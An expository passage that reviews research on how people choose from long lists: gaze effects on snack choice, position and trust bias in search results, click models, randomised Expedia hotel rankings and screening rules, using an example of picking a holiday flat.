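Looking at an option brings it into the seen set. Thomas and colleagues asked whether looking longer at a snack also makes a person more likely to choose it. They estimated each snack's chance of being chosen from the ratings, then checked whether people chose the snack they looked at longest more often than those estimates predicted. All 49 participants did, by 1.7 to 75 percentage points.

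To explain this, the researchers let gaze change a snack's value during the decision:

value = g × (l + ζ) + (1 − g) × γ × l

Here l is the snack's rating, rescaled from 1 to 7, and g is the share of the time the person spends looking at it. The snack gets a bonus ζ while the person looks at it, and γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks its value while they look elsewhere. In the probabilistic satisficing model, the estimates averaged about 1.4 for ζ and 0.6 for γ.

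A snack rated 5 that gets 40% of the looking time has a value of 0.4 × 6.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 5 = 4.4. A snack rated 6 that gets 10% has a value of 0.1 × 7.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 6 = 4.0. The person is more likely to choose the first snack, although they like the second better.

Thomas and colleagues fitted three kinds of model, each with and without this gaze effect. One was probabilistic satisficing. In the other two, support for each snack builds up over time until one reaches a threshold and is chosen. Support depends on the snack's own value in the independent version, and on how it compares with the best of the others in the relative version. Depending on set size, a model with the gaze effect fitted best for 82% to 94% of people. Probabilistic satisficing was the best fit for more people than either of the other two at every set size, but the relative version came closest to reproducing the link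 between looking and choosing. The overall difference in fit between these two was not statistically reliable, so it remains unclear which process people use.

These findings link looking to choosing, but people's preferences could be causing them to look. People look longer at things that appeal to them at that moment, and a single rating can miss a passing craving. They may also have already decided and be looking at their choice while they reach for the key. Thomas and colleagues, replying to reviewers who raised the issue, said that in their data looking and preference influence each other.

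*Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* reanalyses earlier experiments in which people chose between two snacks, and argues that people may look at an option because they have already chosen it. If looking at a snack multiplied its value, the last look should have mattered more when a person liked both snacks a lot, but it did not. People who chose the snack they had rated lower should also have spent especially long looking at it, but they had not. A model in which people decide first and then look at the chosen snack explained why people tend to choose what they looked at last, but it did not fully explain the link between total looking time and choice.

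Experiments that control attention give better evidence about causes. Pleskac, Yu and colleagues (2023) manipulated attention while people made choices based on preference and matched choices based on perception. Attention had a larger effect on the preference choices, which suggests that it changes how much people value an option. According to *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice*, manipulating attention does shift choices, but controlling only which option people look at first does not. People chose that first option 50.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 49.7% to 51.6%).

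That last result can be consistent with the advantage of the central snacks, which students looked at first. Its chance level of 50% implies two options, and a person choosing between two nearly always sees both. With 16 snacks and five or six looks, an early look also determines whether a snack is seen at all. In long lists, this probably matters more than extra looking time, which may tip the choice between two flats a person is already comparing but can't help the flat at rank 37 if the person never reaches it.

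### Options that take minutes to read

Snack pictures suit eye-tracking because the students already knew what a Snickers bar tastes like, so they could learn nearly everything they needed from one fixation. Lu and Hutchinson, drawing on reading research, note that people take in one product image in a single fixation but only 5 to 7 letters of text. A 40-word description of a flat has about 240 characters, so reading it takes around 40 fixations, or 12 seconds at 0.3 seconds each. Reading all 50 descriptions would take ten minutes, not counting any time spent opening the pages.

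Someone who looks at 20 flats has mostly seen 20 photos and perhaps 20 prices. An eye-tracker would count all 20 as seen, just as it would 20 snacks, but the person knows far less about the flats. The finding that people choose the best option they have seen roughly 70% to 84% of the time does not apply to flats, because it depends on people knowing an option's value once they have looked at it. They would have to open each flat's page to learn its value.

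Forgetting is also likely to be a bigger problem for a person comparing flats over an evening, who has to rely on saved favourites, open tabs or notes. Students lost track of their best snack after four more looks, which took little more than a second. Reutskaja and colleagues suggest that the rush may have helped, since short-term memory works better over a few seconds.

Reutskaja and colleagues expect people to behave similarly without a deadline when they face a lot of information, such as a long list of investment funds. They suggest that a person might consider only a fraction of the funds, and that position, colour and font size might affect which ones. They did not test this. A fund's name and font size can attract the eye, but a person can't judge the fund's worth from them the way they can judge a familiar snack's worth from its picture.

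## How rank in a list decides what is looked at

In the eye-tracking experiments, snacks were placed at random, so students could learn nothing about a snack from its position. Search engines and online shops usually put the options that seem most suitable at the top, and someone who asks an assistant for 50 flats will probably assume that its list is ordered the same way. Starting at rank 1 takes them the least effort, and the flat there is probably one of the better ones. Both reasons lead people to click near the top, so researchers have to change the order of a list to separate their effects.

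### Eyes and clicks on a page of search results

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) asked 34 Cornell undergraduates to answer ten questions using Google. For five questions, the students had to find a particular page, such as the homepage of the statistician Michael Jordan. For the other five, they had to find a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. They typed their own queries and usually got ten results per page, each with a title, a short extract and an address. The researchers obtained usable eye-tracking data from 29 of the students.

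Students looked at the first two results almost equally often, usually within their first few fixations. They looked at each lower result less often, down to about rank 6, where the visible part of the page ended. Students who scrolled past that point looked at each of the remaining results about equally often.

The researchers also recorded which results students had looked at before they clicked:

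| Result | Looked at before a click on rank 1 | Before a click on rank 3 | Before a click on rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 91% | 74% | 55% |
| Rank 2 | 57% | 83% | 64% |
| Rank 3 | 30% | 96% | 82% |
| Rank 4 | 17% | 48% | 64% |
| Rank 5 | 9% | 22% | 100% |
| Rank 6 | 4% | 9% | 18% |
| Average number seen, of these six | 2.1 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

Students presumably always looked at a result before clicking it, so the 91% and 96% fall short of 100% because of eye-tracker errors. Those who clicked the first result had looked at about two of the first six. Those who clicked the fifth had looked at an average of only 2.6 of the four above it, so they had not looked at every result in order.

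Students chose fairly well among the results they looked at. When they skipped a result and clicked one further down, independent judges, who saw the results in random order, preferred the clicked one 81% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%, and two judges agreed with each other 90% of the time.

### Effort or trust

Students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more often, perhaps simply because it was better. To find out, Joachims and colleagues ran a second study in which they changed the order of Google's results before students saw them. Of the 16 students with usable eye-tracking data, six saw the normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole list reversed. None of the students suspected that the results had been changed.

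With the list reversed, students looked at more results but clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80. The average rank they clicked went from 2.66 to 4.03. If they had clicked the same pages as before, the average rank in a list of ten would have been 11 − 2.66 = 8.34, so the average moved only about a quarter of the way from 2.66 to 8.34. This is a rough estimate because the group had five students.

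The researchers compared students' clicks on the top two results with the judges' opinions of them. These are the pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the two, with the normal and swapped orders combined:

| Judges' opinion | Clicked the first | Clicked the second |
|---|---|---|
| First result more relevant | 34 | 2 |
| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 |
| Second result more relevant | 15 | 9 |

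Students clicked the better result 94% of the time when it came first, but only 38% of the time when it came second. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, meaning that people click a highly ranked result partly because they trust the search engine's ranking.

The table doesn't prove that trust is the cause, because it includes students who clicked the first result before looking at the second. In the first study, they made up 43% of clicks on the first result. These students may have clicked it because it seemed good enough on its own.

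Trusting the order is also a sensible rule of thumb. In the normal order, the judges preferred Google's first result to its second on 36 pages and the second to the first on 20. People use rank as a cue, like a brand name, and rely on it more when they can't easily judge the options themselves. According to *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank on web search* (2007), people looking for information try the top results even when they think those results are less relevant. People looking for a particular website do this less, because they can usually recognise it from its entry in the list.

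### A replication in Hamburg

The best-known claim about trust comes from *In Google We Trust* (Pan, Gay and colleagues, 2007), which found that students strongly favoured higher links even when their extracts were less relevant. When the researchers made the results worse, students examined them more carefully but were still less successful at the tasks. This paper and the 2005 study are probably not independent evidence, because all five of the 2005 researchers worked on both, and both used ten tasks and the same three orderings of results.

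In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment with 25 German students in 2016. The students searched for things such as the website of Hamburg's zoo, using result pages the researchers had prepared.

| | Normal order | Top two swapped | Whole list reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the results page | 16.5 seconds | 23.4 seconds | 37.6 seconds |
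| Fixations | 57 | 80 | 140 |
| Share of first clicks on Google's top result | about 80% | about 55% | about 50% |

In the reversed list, Google's top result still received about half of the first clicks, even though it was at the bottom. Schultheiß and colleagues then estimated how strongly a result's position and relevance were related to students' looking and clicking. They used F-values, which are larger when a factor explains more of the variation compared with chance. Position was more strongly related to looking than relevance was, with an F-value of 7.5 compared with 3.6. For clicking, relevance had the stronger relationship, with an F-value of 33.7 compared with 8.3 for position.

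Pan and colleagues had outside judges rate the relevance of the results, while the German students in Schultheiß and colleagues' study rated the results themselves after each task. Schultheiß and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the ratings come from the people who made the choices. But a student who had just found the answer on a page had good reason to rate it as relevant, so part of the link between relevance and clicking may exist because clicking a result affected its rating. Most of the students were also taking subjects related to library and information management, and may have been better than average at judging results.

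Both experiments therefore show that order influences where people look, but their results differ on how much it sways people once they have looked. Both used pages of ten plain links, with no advertisements or AI-written summary above them. A student who distrusted the order could check the whole page in 38 seconds. At the same pace, a list of 50 would take more than three minutes.

### Two models of looking and clicking

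Search engine companies want to learn from clicks, which are plentiful and easy to collect. But a result may get few clicks either because it is poor or because nobody saw it. Schultheiß and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis in which the first result received 31% of clicks and the first five more than two-thirds. They also cite a comparison in which judges rated top results as only slightly more relevant than results much further down.

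Researchers therefore build click models, which are formulas for how people look through a list and click. Most assume that a person must examine a result before clicking it, which is called the examination hypothesis (Guo, Liu and Wang, 2009, *Efficient Multiple-Click Models in Web Search*). The probability of a click is then the probability that the person examines the result times the probability that they find it attractive once they do. This has the same form as the formula for consideration sets.

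The position model adds the assumption that the probability of examining a result depends only on its rank. Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, write it as

P(click on u at rank p) = α(u) × β(p)

where α(u) is how attractive result u is and β(p) is the probability that a person examines rank p. Suppose everyone examines rank 1 and one person in ten examines rank 10. A flat that attracts 20% of the people who examine it gets clicks from 20% of people at rank 1. A much better flat that attracts 50% gets clicks from only 5% of people at rank 10, so it looks four times worse in the raw data.

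To correct for this, engineers can divide each click by the probability of examination, so that a click at rank 10 counts as ten clicks. *Position bias in features* (2024) describes this method, called inverse propensity weighting, as a way to train ranking systems without the bias. It works only if the estimates of β are right. To estimate β, engineers need to see the same result at different ranks so they can separate its attractiveness from the effect of its position.

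The position model also does not account for the results above a given one. Chapelle and Zhang give the example of a list whose top two pages are equally relevant. A person clicks the first, finds what they wanted and leaves, so the second gets no click.

The cascade model takes this into account. A person examines the results one at a time from the top, clicks the first one that is good enough and never returns. If r(i) is the probability that the result at rank i is good enough, then

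P(click at rank i) = r(i) × (1 − r(1)) × (1 − r(2)) × … × (1 − r(i−1))

In the cascade model, people satisfice in the order set by the list. This model and the position model predict different effects when two results swap places. Suppose flats A and B are the top two results, and A attracts 60% of the people who examine it while B attracts 30%. In the cascade model, A gets 30% fewer clicks in second place than in first, because 30% of people have already stopped at B. B gets 60% fewer, because 60% have already stopped at A. In the position model, both flats lose the same percentage of their clicks when they move from first place to second.

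Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, tested such predictions by changing the order of results on a major search engine and recording how clicks changed. The cascade model best explained clicks at the early ranks. It did less well near the bottom of the page, which Guo and colleagues attribute mostly to its assumption that people click only once. Models in which attention simply declines with rank, or in which some users click rank 1 indiscriminately, did not explain the data well.

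### How far down a cascade goes

In the cascade model, a person reaches rank i only if none of the results above it satisfied them. If each result satisfies with probability 0.3, the probability of reaching rank i is 0.7 to the power i − 1. Adding these probabilities over a list of N options gives the expected number examined:

(1 − 0.7^N) / 0.3

This is 3.24 for a list of 10 and 3.33 for a list of 100. The extra 90 options add less than a tenth of an option to what the person examines, and the share examined falls from 32% to 3.3%. Fussier people look further:

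| Chance that an option satisfies | Examined in a list of 10 | In a list of 50 | In a list of 100 | Chance of reaching rank 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.24 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1 in 380,000 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 9.95 | 10.0 | 2.3% |
| 5% | 8.0 | 18.5 | 19.9 | 16% |

The person in the running example, who looks at 20 of the 50 flats, is close to the bottom row.

People also stop sooner when the list is well sorted. Suppose one option has a 60% chance of satisfying a person, the next four have chances of 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, and another five have a 10% chance each. A person who goes down the list and stops at the first satisfactory option examines 2.1 options on average if the best come first, and 5.8 if the order is reversed. The students also spent longer on reversed pages. When people look through a list for a long time, it may therefore be because the options at the top were poor.

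The eye-tracking data show that the cascade model is only an approximation. Students often skipped results on the way down, and about half the time they had looked at the result just below the one they clicked. The model can still predict clicks well if these departures have little effect on the final choice.

### Opening several pages

Someone choosing a flat usually opens several before booking. Chapelle and Zhang extended the cascade model to allow for several clicks. In their model, a person who examines a result clicks it if its entry in the list attracts them, and stops if the page satisfies them. If they don't click, or the page doesn't satisfy them, they go on to the next result with probability γ and give up with probability 1 − γ. Chapelle and Zhang call γ the person's perseverance. The cascade model is the special case in which γ is 1 and every clicked page satisfies.

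They tested the model on 58 million search sessions in the United Kingdom. They set aside every session in which a given result stood first, fitted the model to the other sessions, and used it to predict how often people would click that result at rank 1. The predictions were most accurate with γ = 0.9 and were better than those of the cascade and position models.

Suppose 25% of the people who examine a flat click on it, and 20% of those who read its page are satisfied and stop looking. If people never give up, they examine 18.5 of 50 flats on average and open 4.6 pages, close to the 20 and 5 in the running example. If they have a 90% chance of continuing after each flat that doesn't satisfy them (γ = 0.9), they examine 6.9 and open 1.7. Giving up can therefore matter more than being satisfied. But Chapelle and Zhang estimated γ from pages of ten search results, and people planning a holiday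 may well be more persistent.

People click only one result in most web searches. In about four million sessions from another log, Guo and colleagues counted an average of 1.14 clicks per session, after excluding the most common queries and sessions without clicks. Search logs are therefore better evidence of what people look at first than of how many options they compare.

Models of this kind also have a weakness that more data does not fix. If people who click the first result click the second less often, a cascade model assumes that they looked at it less often. Wang and Pregibon (2010) found in *User browsing models* that, for advertisements in search results, a substantial part of such changes in clicks came from relevance. For example, people who click an advertisement for flats probably want to rent one, and people who skip it may want something else, so the first click is evidence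 of how relevant the next advertisement is to them.

### Hotels in random order

Showing a list in random order is the cleanest way to separate the effect of position from that of quality. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016), a dissertation that led to a 2018 journal article, used data on 166,036 hotel searches from an eight-month experiment by the travel website Expedia. Expedia showed the hotels in random order in about a third of the searches and in its normal ranking in the rest. The average list had 27 hotels.

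In the random lists, a high position could not be a sign of quality, but it still brought clicks. Ursu compared hotels at different ranks with those below rank 20, allowing for price, stars, reviews and location:

| Rank | Extra chance of a click | Extra chance of a booking, once clicked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 6.2 percentage points | 0.0 points |
| 6 to 10 | 2.7 points | −0.1 points |
| 11 to 15 | 1.4 points | −0.1 points |
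| 16 to 20 | 0.8 points | −0.2 points |

These gaps in clicks are large compared with the average click rate of about 4% for a hotel in a random list. None of the differences in bookings is distinguishable from zero. In terms of the consideration-set formula, rank changed a hotel's chance of being considered but not its chance of being booked once considered.

Under Expedia's normal ranking, highly ranked hotels got more clicks and also more bookings per click. The random lists show that the hotels themselves, rather than their high rank, led to the extra bookings per click. Expedia had ranked these hotels highly because people were likely to want them. Ursu estimates the average effect of position at $2.64, whereas earlier studies without randomised lists had produced figures as high as $35.

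The finding about bookings may have a weakness. People who click a hotel at rank 25 have searched longer than most and may be keener to book, which could hide a real advantage that high-ranked hotels have after the click. The data also leave out every search that ended without a click, so we can't tell from them how many people gave up on the random lists.

Ursu also asked why people click near the top. Expedia usually reserved ranks 5, 11, 17 and 23 for "opaque offers", advertisements for an unnamed hotel at a discount. An offer at rank 5 moves the fifth hotel down to rank 6, although it is still fifth among the hotels. People clicked hotels moved down this way less often. Ursu concludes that the extra effort of reaching lower positions explains the effect of rank better than people expecting higher-ranked hotels to be better.

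This doesn't rule out the trust bias that Joachims and colleagues described. The offers began at rank 5, so they don't test whether people trust the first hotel more than the second. An eye-catching advertisement may also have distracted people from the hotel below it. And travellers can see a hotel's price, stars and photograph in the list, so they need to rely on its rank less than someone searching for a fact does.

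If rank matters mainly because it affects which options people look at, a good option should gain more from a high rank than a poor one. In the position model, moving from a rank that 10% of people examine to one that everyone examines adds 45 percentage points to the click rate of a flat with 50% attractiveness, but only 9 points for a flat with 10% attractiveness. Greminger (2022) found this pattern in the same random Expedia lists, where cheaper and more desirable hotels benefited more from high positions. In Ursu's simulations, sorting hotels by their estimated value to travellers was worth $28.69 per person on average, and at least 40% of that came from less effort spent searching.

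### Changing opinions by changing the order

If people read only the top of a list, whoever sets its order can also influence what they believe. Epstein and Li (2024) recruited 378 people online in 2016 for *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* All of them said they had no strong beliefs about artificial intelligence. They read a short paragraph for AI and another against it, and said which side they favoured. They then had up to 15 minutes to research AI on a mock search engine with 30 real web pages, six to a screen, before answering again.

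Every participant could open the same 30 pages. One group saw them sorted from most to least favourable to AI, another saw the opposite order, and a control group saw favourable and unfavourable pages alternating. At two minutes a page, a person could read seven or eight in the time allowed, so someone who started at the top of a sorted list would read mostly one side.

Of the 246 people in the two biased groups, 124 favoured the promoted side before the search and 155 afterwards. Epstein and Li call this increase of 31 a "manipulation power" of 25%, because 31 is a quarter of 124. As a share of the whole group, support rose from 50% to 63%. Manipulation power depends heavily on the starting number. If only 20 people had favoured the promoted side at first, the same increase would have been 155%. Manipulation power was 31% for opinions on fracking and 18% for opinions on whether people are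 born gay. In the AI experiment, 38% of the people in the biased groups noticed that the results were biased.

Epstein has studied this "search engine manipulation effect" since 2013, mostly in elections, and his claims about its size are controversial. Zweig notes in *Watching the watchers* that the summary of the original 2015 paper reports shifts of 20% or more among undecided voters, while in articles and interviews Epstein cites shifts of up to 80% in some demographic groups. The magazine Reason points out that participants in the early experiments were researching a foreign election they knew nothing about.

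Real voters also hear from friends, newspapers and campaigns, and few vote right after a 15-minute search. The experiments show that order can sway people who have no firm view and no other source of information, but they don't show how many votes it changes. The basic effect has held up in further tests, although Epstein was involved in many of them. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) replicated it in experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries, and also tested changes to the results page that might weaken it.

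Epstein and Li suggest, but did not test, that biased results might also influence people undecided about where to go on holiday or which car to buy. Such choices differ from opinions on fracking, because someone choosing a flat can compare prices and photographs directly, while a reader who has seen seven articles against fracking does not know what the other 23 contain.

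## Rules that discard options without full evaluation

Weighing every flat's strengths against its weaknesses (a compensatory comparison) would take a lot of work, so people often use a screening rule first to drop most of the flats they have seen. Researchers have defined half a dozen such rules precisely enough to test.

### Six flats and four features

Suppose a person has looked at these six flats:

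| Flat | Price per night | Walk to the beach | Guest rating | Size | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €130 | 0 min | 9 | 80 m² | 7.2 |
| B | €90 | 10 min | 8 | 40 m² | 6.7 |
| C | €70 | 16 min | 6 | 40 m² | 6.2 |
| D | €110 | 4 min | 8 | 50 m² | 6.9 |
| E | €100 | 8 min | 6 | 70 m² | 6.5 |
| F | €150 | 2 min | 7 | 100 m² | 5.9 |

The last column shows the scores from a full compensatory comparison. Each flat gets one point for every 10 euros its price is below 170, ten points for location minus half a point per minute of walking, points equal to its guest rating, and one point per 10 square metres. The person weights these scores by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and adds them up. Flat A wins with 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.1 × 8 = 7.2, because its position on the beach makes up for its price.

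Under a **conjunctive** rule, a flat must meet a minimum standard on every feature. Suppose the person wants a flat with a price of at most 120 euros, a walk of at most 15 minutes, a rating of at least 7 and an area of at least 40 square metres. Only B and D pass. The person drops A because it costs 10 euros too much.

Under a **disjunctive** rule, one outstanding feature is enough for an option to be considered. Someone who considers any flat that costs 75 euros or less, and any flat within two minutes of the beach, keeps A, C and F. One of these has the best weighted score of all the flats, and the other two have the worst.

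*Probabilistic Subset-Conjunctive Models for Heterogeneous Consumers* (Jedidi and Kohli, 2005) proposed a **subset conjunctive** rule, under which an option must satisfy at least t of m criteria. Suppose the person's four criteria for a flat are a price of at most 100 euros, a location within 5 minutes, a rating of at least 8 and a size of at least 60 square metres. With t = 1, which is a disjunctive rule, all six flats pass. With t = 2 only C fails, and with t = 3 only A passes. With t = 4, which is a conjunctive rule, none pass. People can also use this rule when information is missing. If t = 2 and a flat meets the price and location criteria, it passes even if the listing leaves out its size.

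Under a **disjunction of conjunctions**, a person considers any option that meets every requirement in at least one of several sets. For example, they might consider a flat that is good on both price and size, or one that is good on both location and rating. E passes on price and size, and A and D pass on location and rating.

Under a **lexicographic** rule, the person ranks the flats by the most important feature and uses the next feature only to break ties. By price, the order is C, B, E, D, A, F. Someone who books the top flat gets C, which has the second-lowest weighted score. To use the rule for screening, they also need a cutoff, such as keeping the three cheapest.

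Under **elimination by aspects**, the person picks a yes-or-no property, called an aspect, drops every option without it, and repeats until one option is left. If they start with a good price, B, C and E remain. None of these is within 5 minutes of the beach, so the person skips that aspect. A rating of 8 or more leaves only B.

| Rule, as applied above | Flats kept | Best of these by weighted score |
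|---|---|---|
| Weighted score, top three | A, B, D | A (7.2) |
| Conjunctive | B, D | D (6.9) |
| Disjunctive | A, C, F | A (7.2) |
| Subset conjunctive, t = 2 | A, B, D, E, F | A (7.2) |
| Disjunction of conjunctions | A, D, E | A (7.2) |
| Lexicographic, three cheapest | B, C, E | B (6.7) |
| Elimination by aspects, price first | B | B (6.7) |

Three of the six rules eliminate A, each time because of its price. The cutoffs matter as much as the type of rule, since raising the conjunctive rule's price limit from 120 to 130 euros would keep A in the set.

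### Elimination by aspects when the order varies

In the example above, the person always starts with price. In the original theory, which the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1972, the order is a matter of chance. Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, give his formula for the probability that a person chooses option x from a set S:

P(x, S) = Σ (w_k / W) × P(x, S_k)

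The sum runs over the aspects k that x has and at least one other option in S lacks. w_k is the weight of aspect k, and W is the total weight of the aspects that some but not all options in S have. S_k is what remains of S after the person drops the options without k. The formula is then applied to S_k, and so on until one option is left.

The four "good" levels are the aspects, with weights of 4 for price, 3 for location, 2 for rating and 1 for size. The person starts with price 40% of the time, which leaves B, C and E. These flats differ only in rating and size, so B wins two times in three and E one time in three. The person starts with location 30% of the time, which leaves A, D and F. A then always wins, because it has every good feature that D and F have and one more. The same calculation for the other two starting points gives overall chances of about 46% for A, 37% for B and 18% for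 E.

C, D and F have no chance of being chosen. D has the second-best weighted score and costs 20 euros less than A, but both prices are above the cutoff, and the rule ignores by how much.

Tversky thought that the order in which a person considers aspects is fixed at any one moment, and that the probabilities reflect the different states of mind the person may be in at different times. The same person could book A one day and B the next without having changed what they care about.

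Elimination by aspects also handles near-duplicates better than many other models. Kohli and Jedidi use an example from the economist Gérard Debreu. A person slightly prefers a Beethoven recording to a Debussy one, and a shop then adds a second, equally good recording of the same Beethoven symphony. In the standard logit model, each of the three recordings would have roughly a one-in-three chance of being chosen. Under elimination by aspects, the person still mainly chooses between the composers, so the Debussy keeps nearly a one-in-two chance and the Beethoven recordings get about one in four each. Two almost identical flats in one building on a list would likewise split the bookings that either would get without the other.

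### Which rules people use

In the MIT car-sorting study, where judges classified 76% of respondents as using a simple rule, the researchers also asked respondents to explain their rules. Hauser and colleagues report that they described disjunctions of conjunctions. Their review also lists results for other products:

| Product | Finding | How the researchers found out |
|---|---|---|
| Air conditioners | 89% screened, 67% decided in two stages | recorded people's thinking |
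| Cars | 86% used a non-compensatory rule | traced the decision process |
| Cameras | 92% probably used a non-compensatory screening rule | inferred it from choices |
| Computers | 58% fitted a lexicographic rule best | inferred it from answers |
| Smartphones | 56% fitted a lexicographic rule best | inferred it from answers |

These percentages aren't comparable, because a person can screen on price and then weigh everything else. The lower figures for computers and smartphones cover only a single rule, so they don't show that people screened less.

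The camera result comes from Gilbride and Allenby (2004), *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*. Each respondent chose one of six cameras or none, and the cameras differed on seven features. The researchers saw only the final choices and used a statistical model to infer how people had screened. A surprisingly high share, 92%, probably screened, even though six cameras are few enough to compare in full. Their 2006 paper, *Estimating Heterogeneous EBA and Economic Screening Rule Choice Models*, found that a model in which people screen first and then weigh all the features of the remaining options fitted better than pure elimination by aspects.

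The conjunctive rule is common for everyday purchases too. In *Which decision heuristics are used in consideration set formation?*, Laroche, Kim and Matsui (2003) compared five rules, two of them compensatory, that consumers might use to choose beer brands and fast-food outlets. The conjunctive rule was the most common for both.

Bell, Lee and Russell's *An Empirical Model of Screening Rule Choice* models the choices of 500 Americans who bought a new car in 2012 and considered only compact cars. Most considered only one car. The model estimates that nearly all of them screened on brand, about three-quarters on engine power and on fuel economy, and about half on price. Price may matter less here because compact cars cost similar amounts. People also set lower thresholds for the brand they already owned.

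Bell and colleagues also estimate that considering one more car takes effort equivalent to $2,478 on average. That seems high for reading a few reviews and taking a test drive. The model treats every compact car in the data as available to every buyer, so the estimate probably also includes the effect of buyers not knowing about a car. The model allows only conjunctive rules, so it can estimate which features people screen on but can't show that they screen.

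### Why a weighted score is hard to rule out

A model that assumes a compensatory comparison often predicts people's answers as well as a model that assumes screening. A battery manufacturer showed 175 buyers in shopping malls 32 descriptions of batteries, which differed in six features, including price, brand and life, and asked which ones they would consider. Jedidi and Kohli's subset conjunctive model, which assumes screening, predicted the answers about as well as a compensatory weighted score. The test was not very demanding, because the shoppers turned down only 18% of the batteries on average, so a guess that they would accept every battery would have been right 82% of the time.

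If features are yes-or-no, a weighted score with a cutoff can reproduce conjunctive rules, disjunctive rules and rules such as "at least three of four". For the last of these, a person can give each feature one point and keep flats with three points or more. Raising the cutoff to four makes the rule conjunctive, and lowering it to one makes it disjunctive.

A weighted score can also reproduce a lexicographic rule. If four yes-or-no features have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, a flat without the first feature can get at most 7 points, so it always scores lower than a flat that has it. Researchers therefore often test a restricted score, in which the most important feature can count, for example, at most four times as much as the least important. Screening models usually predict better than the restricted score, but only about as well as an unrestricted one.

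The distinction still matters for predicting what happens when a product changes. Hauser and colleagues describe a study of handheld GPS devices from two brands, Magellan and Garmin. In a weighted-score model, Magellan was the more attractive brand on average, so a device would gain buyers by switching from Garmin to Magellan. In a screening model, only 12% of respondents screened on brand, and 82% of those preferred Garmin. Brand had no effect on whether everyone else considered a device, so the same switch would lose buyers. The screening model also predicted people's later answers better.

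In the same study, the weighted score predicted that an extra-bright display would raise a device's share by 11% even if it added $50 to the price. The screening model predicted 2%, because people who insisted on a bright display also tended to reject high prices.

People's stated cutoffs are not always firm. In some surveys, respondents choose products with features they had earlier called unacceptable. Someone who says "nothing above 120 euros" may still book flat A at 130 if they see the view. Screening rules may therefore be better at describing how people skim than what they would accept after a closer look.

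### When people are more likely to screen

Payne reported in 1976 that people use simplifying rules more as the number of options increases. He and other researchers also observed people combining rules, first eliminating some options and then comparing the rest more carefully. According to *The Effects of Task Size and Similarity on the Decision Behavior*, a study of bank loan officers, people who face more options or more features tend to quickly drop any option that misses a cutoff on a single feature. Most earlier evidence came from consumers, so the study tested whether experienced professionals do the same.

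Hauser and colleagues list other conditions that affect how much people screen, besides time pressure and an early stage of the decision. People screen more when features are easy to quantify, when they know the type of product well, and when they mainly want to get the task done. They screen less when a product has really new features, because they have no rules for it yet. A person choosing a flat in an unfamiliar town may therefore have a firm rule about price but none about neighbourhoods.

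Filters make simple rules easier to apply online, but people also have more time there and can look up details more easily, so they need such rules less. Hauser (2014) argues in *Consideration-set heuristics* that screening by simple rules is rational when there are many products or features to evaluate.

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, watched people change their approach from one choice to the next. Sixteen students at Duke University made 40 choices, each from four gambles with payoffs of up to $9.99. The gambles had the same four possible outcomes, and the probability of an outcome worked like the weight of a feature. The computer hid the numbers behind boxes that opened when the student moved the cursor over them. For half the choices, the students had only 15 seconds.

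| | No time limit | 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35 | 17 |
| Time per box | 0.67 seconds | 0.49 seconds |
| Share of time on the most likely outcome | 37% | 40% |
| Accuracy in the first 20 choices | 63% | 33% |
| Accuracy in the last 20 choices | 61% | 63% |

Accuracy here is how much a student's choice improved expected payoff over a random pick, as a share of the largest possible improvement. Students' accuracy was poor under time pressure at first but caught up by the second half. When one outcome was much more likely than the others, they also switched to comparing all four gambles one outcome at a time. Time pressure had a similar effect, but it was small and may have been due to chance. The experiment shows that people can adapt, but with only 16 students, it doesn't show how many shoppers do.

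### How accurate the rules are

Payne and colleagues used computer simulations to measure how much accuracy people lose by using simple rules. They generated choices among 2, 5 or 8 options with 2, 5 or 8 features and applied ten rules to each. They measured effort by counting basic steps, such as reading a value, comparing two values or multiplying. The best option was the one with the highest weighted score, and they defined accuracy as in the experiment. In the example above, a random pick averages 6.57 and the best flat scores 7.2, so someone who books flat D, which scores 6.9, is 53% accurate.

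An option is dominated if another option is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. The researchers ran the simulations with and without dominated options:

| Rule | Steps | Similar weights | One feature matters most | Similar weights, none dominated | One feature matters most, none dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | 160 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sum without weights | 85 | 89% | 67% | 41% | 27% |
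| Lexicographic | 60 | 69% | 90% | 67% | 90% |
| Elimination by aspects | 82–88 | 67% | 66% | 54% | 56% |
| First option that passes every cutoff | 49–61 | 32% | 31% | 3% | 7% |
| Elimination by aspects down to three options, then weighted score | 102–106 | 84% | 79% | 69% | 66% |

No simple rule did well everywhere. Adding up features without weights worked well when the features were about equally important. Picking the best option on the most important feature worked well when that feature mattered far more than the rest. The method in the last row is closest to forming a consideration set and then comparing the options in it. It was 66% to 84% accurate and took about two-thirds of the steps of a full comparison.

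The savings increase with the number of options and features. For two options with two features, a full weighted score took 28 steps and the lexicographic rule took about 21. For eight options with eight features, they took 400 and about 173. The savings on a list of 50 flats are probably larger, but the simulations stopped at eight options, so they are no guide to accuracy on a list that long.

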